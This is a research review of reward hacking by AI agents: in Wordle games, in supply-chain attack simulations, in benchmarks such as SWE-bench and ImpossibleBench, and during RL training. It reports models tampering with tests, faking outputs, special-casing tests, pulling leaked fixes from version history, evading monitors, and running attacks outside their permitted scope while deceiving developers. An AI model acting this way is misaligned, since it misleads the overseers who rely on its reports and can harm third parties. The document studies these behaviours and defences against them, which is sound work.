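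GPT-5.4 mini used the bugs in ten of its 25 series, and the larger GPT-5.4 did so in seven of 25. That difference is small for so few series. A less capable model might also trigger a bug by accident, and the software would still count that as a hack.

The setting often mattered more than the model's skill. Most models hacked more as the games became harder, such as when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. Forbidding hacks reduced but did not eliminate them. Threatening to replace a model that lost had little effect, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under pressure. In series of ten Wordle games, models often played several games before their first hack, but almost always hacked again after it.

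A model can also be more willing to use one exploit than another in the same game. In one run of Wordle, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided not to use the short-guess bug because that would break the rules, but kept looking for where the computer stored the secret word.

Some of these hacks might be innocent. Agents were told they had access to the user's files but not which ones they were allowed to open, so an agent might open the answer file out of curiosity. Roth and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the repeated hacks and the models' written reasoning suggest that many were deliberate.

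### Opposite results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Two tests of the same pair of models gave conflicting results on whether the more capable one goes out of scope more often. On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from simulations in which agents could attack the software supply chain by planting malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack, outside the permitted scope, in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity.

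Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

These rates depend on both willingness and skill, because failed attacks are not counted. If Sol and Astra tried equally often, Astra's greater skill could still give it a higher rate. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often than the other two, so skill at finishing attacks probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

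Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of its attacks may therefore have come more from misjudging whether it had permission than from a willingness to ignore limits.

OpenAI's own test gave the opposite result. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym to check whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond its assigned target. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. These flags cover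 many kinds of misbehaviour, so they don't give a rate of reward hacking.

Both results can be right. OpenAI knew about the behaviour in the Hugging Face attack before it released Astra, and may have trained against it directly. That training might not extend to other behaviour, such as tricking the developers of a software project. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI for omitting the outside findings from its launch announcement, although the system card does describe them. OpenAI later added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

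### What can explain a low rate?

A model may have a low hacking rate because it doesn't use the exploits it finds, the tasks are easy enough to solve honestly, it fails to find the exploits, or nobody detects its hacks.

Researchers can check whether the tasks are too easy by making honest success harder or impossible. The models that almost never hacked on *EvilGenie* hacked in most runs on *ImpossibleBench*, so their low rate on *EvilGenie* was weak evidence of restraint. Mythos Preview's low rate in AISI's exercises is also hard to interpret, because a model skilled at computer hacking can solve more of them as intended.

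Telling a model where an exploit is can show whether it had only failed to find it. In another Wordle experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how hard the answer file was to find, using six levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location, and Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened it every time. At the next level, the file was in the agent's starting folder, where listing the contents would have revealed it. Neither model opened it at that level or any harder one. Both used the answer whenever they knew where it was, so a refusal to use it does not explain why they left the file unopened at the harder levels. The other three models also hacked less as the file became harder to find. However, a model might take the stated location as permission to open the file, so the easiest level may overstate its propensity to hack.

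Undetected hacks are harder to rule out, because the rate that researchers see depends on a third probability:

detected rate = P(find) × P(use | find) × P(detect | use)

The monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol. If it caught 80% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, the true rate fell by about a third. Weaker detection would explain the whole drop only if the monitor caught about half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when told to, so some loss of detection is plausible. But OpenAI stresses that its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, and its monitoring covers actions as well as reasoning.

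METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is better evidence that a model rarely misbehaves when the detection method does not depend on what the model writes about itself. AISI found that, when asked, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time, and that they often did not mention it in their reasoning.

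Two independent detection methods can give a rough estimate of how many hacks both have missed. If the first finds 40, the second finds 30 and 20 appear in both lists, the estimated total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

The two lists contain 50 different hacks out of an estimated total of about 60, so about ten remain undetected. This estimate is too low if the hacks that one method misses are also hard for the other to detect. Planting loopholes and recording their use avoids this problem, but only for the planted loopholes.

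A model that recognises a test may also behave differently in it. AISI calls this the main limitation of its supply-chain results. A model might attack more freely because it thinks nobody can get hurt, or hold back because it thinks someone is watching.

### What a clean test needs

METR, AISI and Roth's team compared finished models that differ in training as well as capability. Pan and colleagues varied model size within one environment, but their agents had no language or general tools. Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models is more useful for studying training than capability.

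A clean test would use one environment, one grader and several models of different sizes from the same family, trained on the same data with the same rewards. Researchers would plant exploits that need different tools, then switch the shell, the network connection and messages between agents on and off separately, which gives eight combinations. Testing four models, with and without a hint that reveals an exploit, would bring the total to 64 conditions. With 200 runs per condition, or 12,800 in total, researchers could measure a hacking rate of 10% to within about four percentage points in each condition.

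The hint would allow a rough estimate of each factor. A model that knows where the exploit is has already found it, so its hacking rate with the hint approximates its propensity. Dividing the rate without the hint by the rate with it gives

P(find) ≈ P(hack without hint) / P(hack with hint)

If a model hacks in 6% of runs without the hint and 30% with it, its propensity to hack once it knows the exploit is about 30%, and it finds the exploit without help in about 20% of runs (6% divided by 30%). The hint should describe the exploit without seeming to approve of it. Otherwise, the estimate of propensity will be too high and the estimate of how often the model finds the exploit will be too low.

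If a test gives models of different sizes the same tasks, the larger ones will solve more of them honestly and may hack less for that reason alone. To control for this, researchers could add tasks with no honest solution and a second set matched to each model's ability. Every model would also need the same token limit. Few outside researchers could run this test on the strongest models, because they would need access to versions that differ only in size.

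## Why does restricting the environment make exploits harder to find, and when does that stop working?

Training can only reinforce an exploit if the agent tries it during a rollout. Restricting the environment removes short, easy exploits and leaves ones that take several unlikely steps. An agent may still find those if it trains for a long time or is more capable.

### Training needs a first success

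*Countdown-Code* (2026) shows how much a model's starting behaviour matters. Models in the study could pass number puzzles by tampering with the test or the target number. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters learned to do this through reinforcement learning alone, and its hacking rate peaked at about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family learned to hack only after the researchers had first fine-tuned it on examples, after which its rate peaked at about 96%. The larger model was able to use the exploit, but it probably rarely or never tried it before fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning had nothing to amplify.

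*SWE-Master* (2026) blocked its coding agent from looking up official fixes throughout training. When the restriction was later lifted, the agent's score fell slightly. The paper suggests that the agent had never learned to use this exploit well, so its attempts to copy a fix worked less often than ordinary problem-solving.

### A one-step exploit and a three-step exploit

Suppose an agent can open a file that contains the answer, and does so in 2% of rollouts. In 10,000 rollouts, the exploit appears about 200 times, which gives training plenty of chances to reinforce it.

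The developer deletes the file. The agent can now get the answer only by finding a service its sandbox may contact, discovering that the service can reach the internet, and using it to download the answer. If the agent takes each of these steps with a probability of 2%, the probability of the whole chain is

0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000008

or eight in a million. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, then gives the chance that the chain appears at least once.

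| Exploit | Average number in 10,000 rollouts | Chance of at least one in 10,000 | Chance of at least one in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 2% | 200 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Three steps at 2% each | 0.08 | 7.7% | 99.97% |
| Three steps at 20% each | 80 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The developer will probably never see the longer exploit in 10,000 rollouts, but it will almost certainly appear in a million. A million is realistic, because *MiMo-V2.6* used about 25,000 rollouts per training step and would reach a million after 40 steps. In the last row, a stronger model takes each step 20% of the time, so it uses the longer exploit about 80 times in 10,000 rollouts.

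### What the example leaves out

In the example, the agent gets one try at each step, but a real agent can try again. With ten independent tries per step, its chance of completing a step rises from 2% to about 18%, and it completes the whole chain in about 61 of every 10,000 rollouts, up from 0.08.

The steps may also depend on each other, because an agent that has started looking for a way around its task may keep looking. Gui saw this in a sandbox with no answers to find. Models usually began with honest work and searched the project's history when they got stuck. If that failed, they searched its raw storage and then the rest of the disk. In one run on a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also tried the blocked network and looked for cached copies of the source code before it gave up and wrote its own plan. If an agent takes the first step 2% of the time but each later step 50% of the time,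 a three-step chain would appear about 50 times in 10,000 rollouts.

An environment may also contain many long exploits. If there are 100 separate chains, each with a probability of eight in a million per rollout, the chance that at least one appears in 10,000 rollouts is again about 99.97%.

For these reasons, the example is too reassuring, but it is too pessimistic in one respect. A single success among thousands of rollouts may change the model too little for it to repeat the exploit, so training might need several successes before the exploit becomes common.

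The calculation also assumes that every step is possible. If the developer has removed every connection to the answer, which is hard to be sure of, one of the probabilities is zero, and no number of rollouts will produce the exploit.

### How the protection wears off

In the example, deleting the file makes the exploit 2,500 times rarer, from 2% of rollouts to 0.0008%. Running 100 times as many rollouts would multiply the expected number of exploits by 100, and making each of the three steps ten times as likely would multiply it by another 1,000. Together these changes would more than cancel the benefit of deleting the file.

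Greater capability has a larger effect on exploits that take more steps. If a model becomes c times as likely to take each step, an exploit of k steps becomes c^k times as likely. Each extra barrier therefore gives less protection against a stronger model. A barrier makes an exploit 50 times rarer if a model gets past it 2% of the time, but only five times rarer if a stronger model gets past it 20% of the time.

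Training can raise these probabilities even if the full exploit has never appeared. Reading settings files and testing network connections are useful for honest debugging, so rewarding honest work can make an agent more likely to do both.

When agents share discoveries, as OpenAI's did through its package service, no single rollout has to contain the whole chain of steps. In the example, each step appears in about 200 of 10,000 rollouts.

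### Competition with honest work

An exploit's share of the model's successes also depends on how often the model solves the task honestly. Suppose each training update multiplies the probabilities of all successful approaches by the same factor. If the model starts by solving a task honestly in 20% of attempts and using an exploit in 2%, the exploit accounts for 2/22, or about 9%, of its successes. As training continues, the model succeeds more often, but the exploit's share stays at 9%. With the three-step exploit, the share would be only 0.004%.

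If the model solves a harder task honestly in only 1% of attempts, the one-step exploit would account for two thirds of the successes. On a blocked task, every success is an exploit, even if the exploit is rare at first.

This simple model would explain a result in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), where training on easier coding problems slowed reward hacking and lowered its final rate. To test whether the hacking only needed more time to spread, the researchers doubled training from 400 to 800 steps, but the rate barely changed.

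Exploits have an advantage over honest solutions because the same exploit may work on hundreds of tasks, while each task needs its own honest solution. A model may therefore learn an exploit on tasks where the honest solution is blocked, then use it on tasks it could have solved honestly.

The length of an exploit also matters. In training MiMo-V2.6, the developers deducted reward from successful rollouts that were much longer than other successes on the same task. Such a deduction favours a one-step exploit over honest work, which usually takes longer. If restrictions mean that the exploit requires a long search, honest work has the advantage instead.

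### Fixes hidden in the version history

In coding benchmarks, closing one route to an exploit can leave others open. As in the Django example, a project's version history may still contain the official fix. Git, the most widely used system for storing such histories, keeps a snapshot of each saved version, and a branch or tag is only a named pointer to a snapshot. Deleting the pointers to later versions can therefore leave their snapshots, including those with the fix, on the disk until Git's clean-up removes them.

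In 2025, researchers reported that agents being tested on SWE-bench were reading fixes from this leftover history. Members of the SWE-bench team said they had already written code to hide later versions and had thought it was enough. They said the problem seemed to affect only newer models. An exploit can therefore go unused in a benchmark until models become capable of using it or more likely to try.

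SWE-bench's developers removed the later history from its environments and did more clean-up in early 2026. According to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, SWE-Bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench had the same weakness. SWE-PolyBench had fixed it in the environments it published, but not in the code for building new ones. SWE-bench Multilingual had removed the other branches but left tags that could still lead to a solution.

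Cleaning only the version history can leave a more common route to the answer open. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, using environments that predated the SWE-bench repair. The auditor concluded that the model had found the fix on the public web in 57% of runs and in the version history in 9%.

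Cursor also compared scores with and without these two routes. Without them, Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, while the newer Opus 4.8 lost 14.1 points. This fits the idea that newer models exploit an existing weakness more, though greater willingness may explain as much of the change as greater ability. Jain reports that the GPT models generally showed smaller gaps between the two scores, and that the models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

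### New routes late in training

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* describes the same problem during training. The Qwen team trained a model to repair real software projects and rewarded it for completing each task. Before training, the team removed the projects' links to their online copies, along with the branches and tags that could lead to later versions.

These precautions stopped working in the later stages of the run, when agents tried to reconnect their local projects to GitHub, download fresh copies or fetch the history with other network tools. This exploit took more steps than the earlier one because the agents had to get the record back from the internet instead of reading it locally. The Qwen team says the agents learned to do this as the model became more capable.

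Agents needed the network for honest work, so the team left it on and added a rule that checked the text of every tool call. If a call contained both a link to a code repository and the name of a program or command that could access the network, the harness blocked it and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

The team inspected rollouts by hand and found that the rule had effectively eliminated reward hacking. The report omits how many rollouts the team read and how often agents had cheated before, so this is weak evidence about rare exploits. The rule also covers only one pattern and might not stop an agent from installing a newer release of the software, one of the routes MiMo-V2.6's developers found.

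With the rule in place, the average rollout grew from 50 turns to 130 during training. The Qwen team presents this as a sign that the model had learned to handle longer tasks. Longer rollouts also give an agent more chances to complete each step of an exploit, so a rule that works early in training may need to be tested again later.

These routes appeared late, as the search argument predicts, but the report does not isolate the cause. Agents might have found them because the model became more capable, because the number of rollouts grew, or because the easier route was gone. Comparing this run with one that kept the old history would help separate these explanations.

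MiMo-V2.6's developers restricted their environments by removing later versions, leftover build files and cached solutions, and by isolating the containers from outside networks. They then used a separate agent to look for remaining exploits. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their clean-up had missed. They reran the agent after each round of repairs, and it repeatedly found more weaknesses. They stopped when it could no longer cheat successfully in any environment.

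Developers can find exploits sooner by telling an agent to look for them. Such an agent tries each step more often than an ordinary agent does, so it can find in thousands of attempts what training might find only after millions. Exploits may still remain when it finds no more. MiMo-V2.6's developers kept auditing rollouts during training, cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks and report that these stayed below 2% of rollouts. However, the evaluation company Vals.ai claims in the title of a post cited by Gui that two thirds of the model's coding tasks leak the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the developers' account.

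Agents may also keep trying after a route has closed. In *FrogNano* (2026), a small coding agent attempted to hack in 3.07% of rollouts but never succeeded, often because the harness or the infrastructure stopped it. Training therefore had no successful exploit to reinforce. But if a later change to the environment opened one of those routes, an agent that kept trying would probably find it quickly.

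### Does closing easy routes select for worse exploits?

After a developer closes the easy routes, the remaining exploits may be fewer but more serious. An agent that once copied an answer from its own disk might now have to break into a server to get it.

The objection is right only if closing the easy route makes agents break in more often, and a change in the mix of exploits is not enough to show that. Suppose 10,000 rollouts contain 200 cases of copying and one break-in. The developer stops the copying, and the next 10,000 rollouts contain one break-in and no other exploits. Break-ins have risen from 0.5% of exploits to 100%, but their number is the same.

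Preventing copying could lead to more break-ins. An agent that finds an answer on its disk has no reason to keep searching, but it may continue if it finds nothing. If 5% of the 200 rollouts that used to contain copying now lead to a break-in, there will be 11 break-ins instead of one. Training may also reinforce each break-in more strongly, as it does with exploits on blocked tasks, because fewer of the other attempts now succeed.

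Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came close to testing this by closing each loophole a model found during training. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes. The model wrote a plan for getting the best result under the rules, and a simulator scored it. After each successful exploit, the researchers added a rule against it, and any later plan that broke that rule earned nothing.

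In the 32 systems based on real regulations, the trained model kept finding loopholes and rediscovered 61% of the weaknesses that authorities had later fixed. A model that saw the growing list of new rules but received no training found 43%. Larger penalties mostly delayed the first discovery. Even when the researchers multiplied the penalties by 20, the trained model found most of the known loopholes.

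The researchers then extended training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of the systems. The best scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept rising. Later plans often reused the same trick in a form that looked more compliant with the new rules, because many of those rules banned the exploit's visible form without removing its cause.

These results support the claim that repeated repairs can select for subtler exploits, but give much less support to the claim about severity. An AI judge rated the severity of the loopholes from 1 to 4. In the systems based on real regulations, loopholes averaged 1.93 both for the trained model and for the untrained model that saw the same kind of feedback. This comparison does not show whether severity rose from one round to the next, and the experiment had no matching training run in which the old loopholes stayed open.

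The model's reward may also have encouraged it to keep looking for something new, because a valid plan earned a bonus for beating the best score so far. The model wrote plans in a simulation and used no tools, so it could not move from copying a file to attacking a server.

Some evidence suggests that new exploits do not fully replace the ones a restriction blocks. When Thaman restricted an environment, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. But these models had already finished training, so the experiment could not show what further training would have selected for.

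It is better to close the easy routes, remove or repair blocked tasks, and count serious exploits separately from minor ones than to leave an easy exploit open as a decoy. A decoy would reward the agent for cheating, and Anthropic's experiments with models trained to hack suggest that this habit can spread to more harmful behaviour. If serious exploits become more common after a repair, the developer will have evidence that the objection applies.

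### When training never finds the intended behaviour

Training can reinforce a behaviour only if the model tries it, and this applies to honest solutions as well as exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this by training four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on text versions of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid puzzles from 2017.

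In one puzzle, the agent is meant to complete laps of a circuit. It earns proxy reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over a single arrow. All four models learned this exploit. The two largest reached a proxy reward of about 22, but their true reward stayed near zero, out of a possible 50 or so. Before training, all four had scored close to the minimum, with no such gap between the two rewards.

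Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models found an easy source of reward too early and never tried completing a lap. The training method compared attempts in groups of four. If a model had a 1% chance of completing a lap on each attempt, about 96% of the groups would contain no completed laps, and comparing attempts within those groups could not favour completing one.

The researchers tried several remedies, mainly on another puzzle in which the agent can take a forbidden shortcut without punishment when its supervisor is absent. One method compared individual actions from the same position, so that training could credit a useful step within a longer attempt. This made no difference because the models had not taken any useful steps to credit. A prompt to explore and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Letting the model see its last ten steps instead of two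 did not help.

They also rewarded the models for choosing words more randomly, a standard way to encourage exploration. A small reward did not remove the exploits, and one ten times as large made the models produce nonsense. Random word choice does not make a model stick to a different plan for many moves.

Making the model larger did not reliably solve the problem. The largest model did better on the shortcut puzzle but still earned much more proxy reward than true reward. On a third puzzle, it learned to reach the goal in one training run but not in others. All the models learned well on a fourth puzzle, where the proxy and true rewards were the same.

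Lack of exploration may not be the whole explanation. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the puzzle and earned a proxy reward of about 24, only slightly more than the 22 that the trained models earned by going back and forth. Even if the trained models had completed some laps, such a small difference in reward would have done little to reinforce laps over going back and forth. In the shortcut puzzle, the forbidden route earns more reward than the safe one whenever the supervisor is away, so a model that found the safe route would still earn more by taking the forbidden one at those times.

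The prompts also did not state the purpose of each puzzle. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model to complete laps, its true reward rose from −9 to 22. Clear instructions can therefore make the intended behaviour more likely, though this model still did worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking did without that instruction.

Çağatan and Zhao did not test agents with tools. Encouraging such agents to explore would carry another risk, because an agent that tries more unusual actions may find a better honest solution but is also more likely to complete a long exploit that the developer's restrictions had made rare.

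## How much does closing routes reduce hacking, and what does it cost?

In the most direct test so far, four changes to an agent's environment cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. The agents had no network connection or contact with each other, so the result covers only local exploits. Developers know about restricting networks and shared services more from practice than from experiments, and those restrictions have greater drawbacks for them.

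### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

Thaman's benchmark consists of multi-step computer tasks that an agent can complete honestly. The agent has a shell, a Python interpreter, and read and write access to files, and it has 15 minutes to work. Its instructions describe the task without mentioning cheating or monitoring. The final grader runs outside the sandbox and recomputes the results, partly on hidden data. Separate rules search the log of commands and file operations for exploits, so a run can count as both a success and an exploit.

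The tasks belong to four families of six steps each. The table breaks down the exploit rates of the two DeepSeek models by family.

| Task family | What the agent does | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | Cleans event logs, then trains and tests a model on them | 0.4% | 12.1% |
| Log forensics | Traces a fault through service logs and writes a script to deal with it | 0.8% | 14.0% |
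| Performance optimisation | Makes a program faster without changing its results | 0.7% | 15.8% |
| File reconstruction | Rebuilds a damaged dataset from fragments | 0.5% | 13.5% |

R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, had a much higher hacking rate in every task family, so the gap does not come from one unusual kind of task.

Thaman sorts the exploits into six categories:

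- leakage, or taking answers from files stored near the task
- tampering with the code or settings that measure the result
- sequence manipulation, or skipping a required step and faking its output
- parser exploits, which satisfy a shallow check of the format without the required content
- special-casing, or writing code that works only for the visible checks
- denial of evaluation, such as making the grader crash or run out of time

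Sequence manipulation was the most common type, at 31% of exploits. In one data-pipeline run, R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report the model's accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script required three numbers and a model file but never opened the file. The agent made up three plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. The submission passed the automatic checks, and only the recomputation on hidden data exposed it. In its reasoning, the agent described this as putting a valid submission first because time was short. Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, so a monitor that looked only for such justifications would miss the other 28%.

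Of the 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits, while GPT-4o used them in 0.9% of runs, o1 in 6.8% and o3 in 11.8%. Only R1-Zero had a higher rate than o3. At each of the four companies, models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning had higher rates. These models also differ in age, skill and safety training, so the pattern alone is not enough to identify the cause.

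Thaman also joined steps into chains of up to seven, in which each step needs the output of earlier ones. Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. In every family, the fifth step is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. Thaman thinks this explains the jump. Moving the hidden check to the second step would test this, because only chains of five or more steps now include one, so its effect can't be separated from that of length.

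Harder versions of the tasks had more data, more decoys and tighter limits, but offered the same exploits. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, and all 13 models cheated more. o3's cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. An environment that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore need more protection against exploits before developers use it for hard ones.

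### Four changes to the environment

Thaman tested four ways of hardening the environment, separately and then together.

| Change | Exploit rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | |
| Random file names, or codes that must carry through every step | 5.2% | 20% |
| Checks that the agent really did each step | 4.4% | 32% |
| No access to leftover answers and grading files | 4.1% | 37% |
| Strict format checks and protected grading files | 3.8% | 42% |
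| All four | 0.8% | 88% |

The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate of 6.5%, so more than one change must stop some of the same exploits. If each change stopped its share independently of the others, the rate with all four would be

6.5% × 0.80 × 0.68 × 0.63 × 0.58 ≈ 1.3%

The measured rate was slightly lower. No single change came close to that rate, because an agent that can't read the answers may still fake a step, and vice versa.

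With all four changes, task success fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Up to 6.5 points of the original 83.2% could have come from runs with exploits, so honest success was between 76.7% and 83.2% before the changes. Afterward, it was between 82.0% and 82.8%. By these averages, honest success fell by at most 1.2 points and may have risen by as much as 6.1. The changes lowered task success so little because honest agents did not need anything that Thaman took away.

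The exact size of the reduction is uncertain. Each model attempted only 40 task instances and 35 chains, so small differences between models mean little. Some rates for individual task families are as low as 0.3%, but a single exploit in ten six-step instances would already give 1.7%, so those figures must rest on more runs or on some kind of weighting. The 13 models' listed exploit rates average about 4.6%, not 6.5%, although their success rates average 83%. Thaman describes the unhardened version as typical of public benchmarks, with no planted exploits, but it contained decoy files that the hardened version removed.

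Because the models had already finished training, the results also don't show how well the changes would hold up during a long training run.

### Hiding the tests or making them read-only

Closing a route hurts performance more when agents also use it for honest work. In *ImpossibleBench*, where agents can pass only by cheating, Zhong and colleagues found that hiding the tests cut cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Programmers normally use tests to learn what their code must do, and the agents no longer could.

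Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored honest performance and stopped agents from passing by editing the tests. An agent could still cheat by writing code that recognised a particular test, changed how the program compared values, or counted calls so that the same input gave different results.

How much the restriction helped depended on the model. On tasks with contradictory tests, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, so making the tests read-only blocked their main method. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their cheats, so they relied less on editing tests.

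Letting agents submit several times and see which tests failed also raised both the average pass rate on the original tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the rate of cheating on the contradictory ones, from 33% to 38%.

These rates may be too low. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained in environments that reward misbehaviour, found that the benchmark's changes had broken the test file in 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and in 66 of 348 with contradictory tests. An agent can pass a test file that won't run only by repairing or replacing it, so some failures that looked honest may have been due only to the broken file.

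### Changing the instructions instead

Stricter instructions can reduce cheating without taking away any access. On the shorter *ImpossibleBench* problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loose instructions and 1% with instructions to stop and explain any flawed test. With the same strict instructions, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

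*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that five of its seven agents cheated more than half the time. A prompt that stressed valid results had a similarly small effect. It lowered the average cheating rate by 6.2 percentage points, but raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's by 8.3.

Instructions not to hack seem to work better when the agent can also report a faulty task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) gave agents nine programming problems with faulty tests or graders. Some agents had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority, some had a written policy against reward hacking, and some had both. According to *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), which summarises the results for eight models, the tool and policy together cut hacking from 23.6% to 5.3%, while a brief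 instruction not to hack cut it only to 16.9%. When agents reported a defect, they were right 99.4% of the time. With only nine faulty problems, the test is weak evidence of how agents would use the tool elsewhere.

### Later models in a sealed sandbox

Newer models still cheat on *ImpossibleBench* in environments that close most of the obvious routes. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran Claude models on the benchmark's shorter problems in containers with no network connection. After each container stopped, the host machine copied the agent's files and tested them in a fresh container. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120.

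In every case of cheating, the model wrote code to pass a test that expected the wrong answer. This requires only a visible test and the ability to write code, so the isolation did not prevent it. No model passed the problems with contradictory tests, which a single special case can't satisfy.

Adding one sentence to the instructions greatly reduced cheating. On the same 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the original instructions, eight times when told that an AI would review its work, six times when told that a person would, six times when told only that the session was recorded, and once when told not to special-case the tests. Honest passes on the original tasks did not fall. Warnings about monitoring might only move cheating to places the model thinks nobody is watching, so Ghosh also gave Sonnet a shell described as unrecorded. Sonnet still cheated four times and did not use that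 shell in any of them, but four cases are too few to settle the question.

Limiting feedback would not have stopped many of these cheats. In 16 of 55 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any test. The agents that cheated also had not had longer runs of failed tests than the agents that did not cheat.

Cheating rates vary widely among other recent models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at impossible coding tasks, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 dilemmas. The attempts covered only 20 tasks. *CheatBench* (2026), which averages results across ten task categories, still finds current frontier models highly prone to cheating.

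*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found rule violations in 71 of 104 apparent passes on SWE-Bench Pro by GPT-5.6 Sol, but in none of 96 by its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Among Anthropic's models, the count was 36 of 49 for Claude Fable 5 and 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1. Because successive models can differ this much, a developer who repairs an environment and changes the model at the same time can't tell which change reduced the cheating. Measuring the repair's effect requires testing the same model before and after it.

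### Adding one kind of access at a time

No published experiment appears to have measured how reward hacking changes when agents gain only network access, or only the ability to start child processes. *ImpossibleBench* compared a simpler set of tools with a fuller one, but the fuller set added several tools at once. The comparisons that blocked websites mostly measured changes in scores, which also fall when agents lose legitimate help.

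*Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on hacking tasks, cites an audit of 464 successful runs on Cybench. In 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests. Removing internet access could have prevented cheating in at most those 16 runs. Without access, the agents might have solved some of the tasks honestly or found another way to cheat.

Communication between agents has been better tested. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with a faulty test that agents could pass only by breaking the rules. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record showing the code their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it.

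Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The shared record did little harm until it contained a cheat. In one experiment, none of 155 agents in teams of seven and two of 159 in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty.

The instructions could also lead agents to cheat. In another experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, before the record had any entries. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

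Rejecting a cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. The rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. A developer who catches a cheat therefore needs to deny it the reward and remove it from anything other agents can read.

Cutting off all communication would also cut off warnings. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 others followed. After one honest agent warned about the faulty test, 12 of 80 did, and after two warnings, 2 of 80 did. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted the cheat: 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

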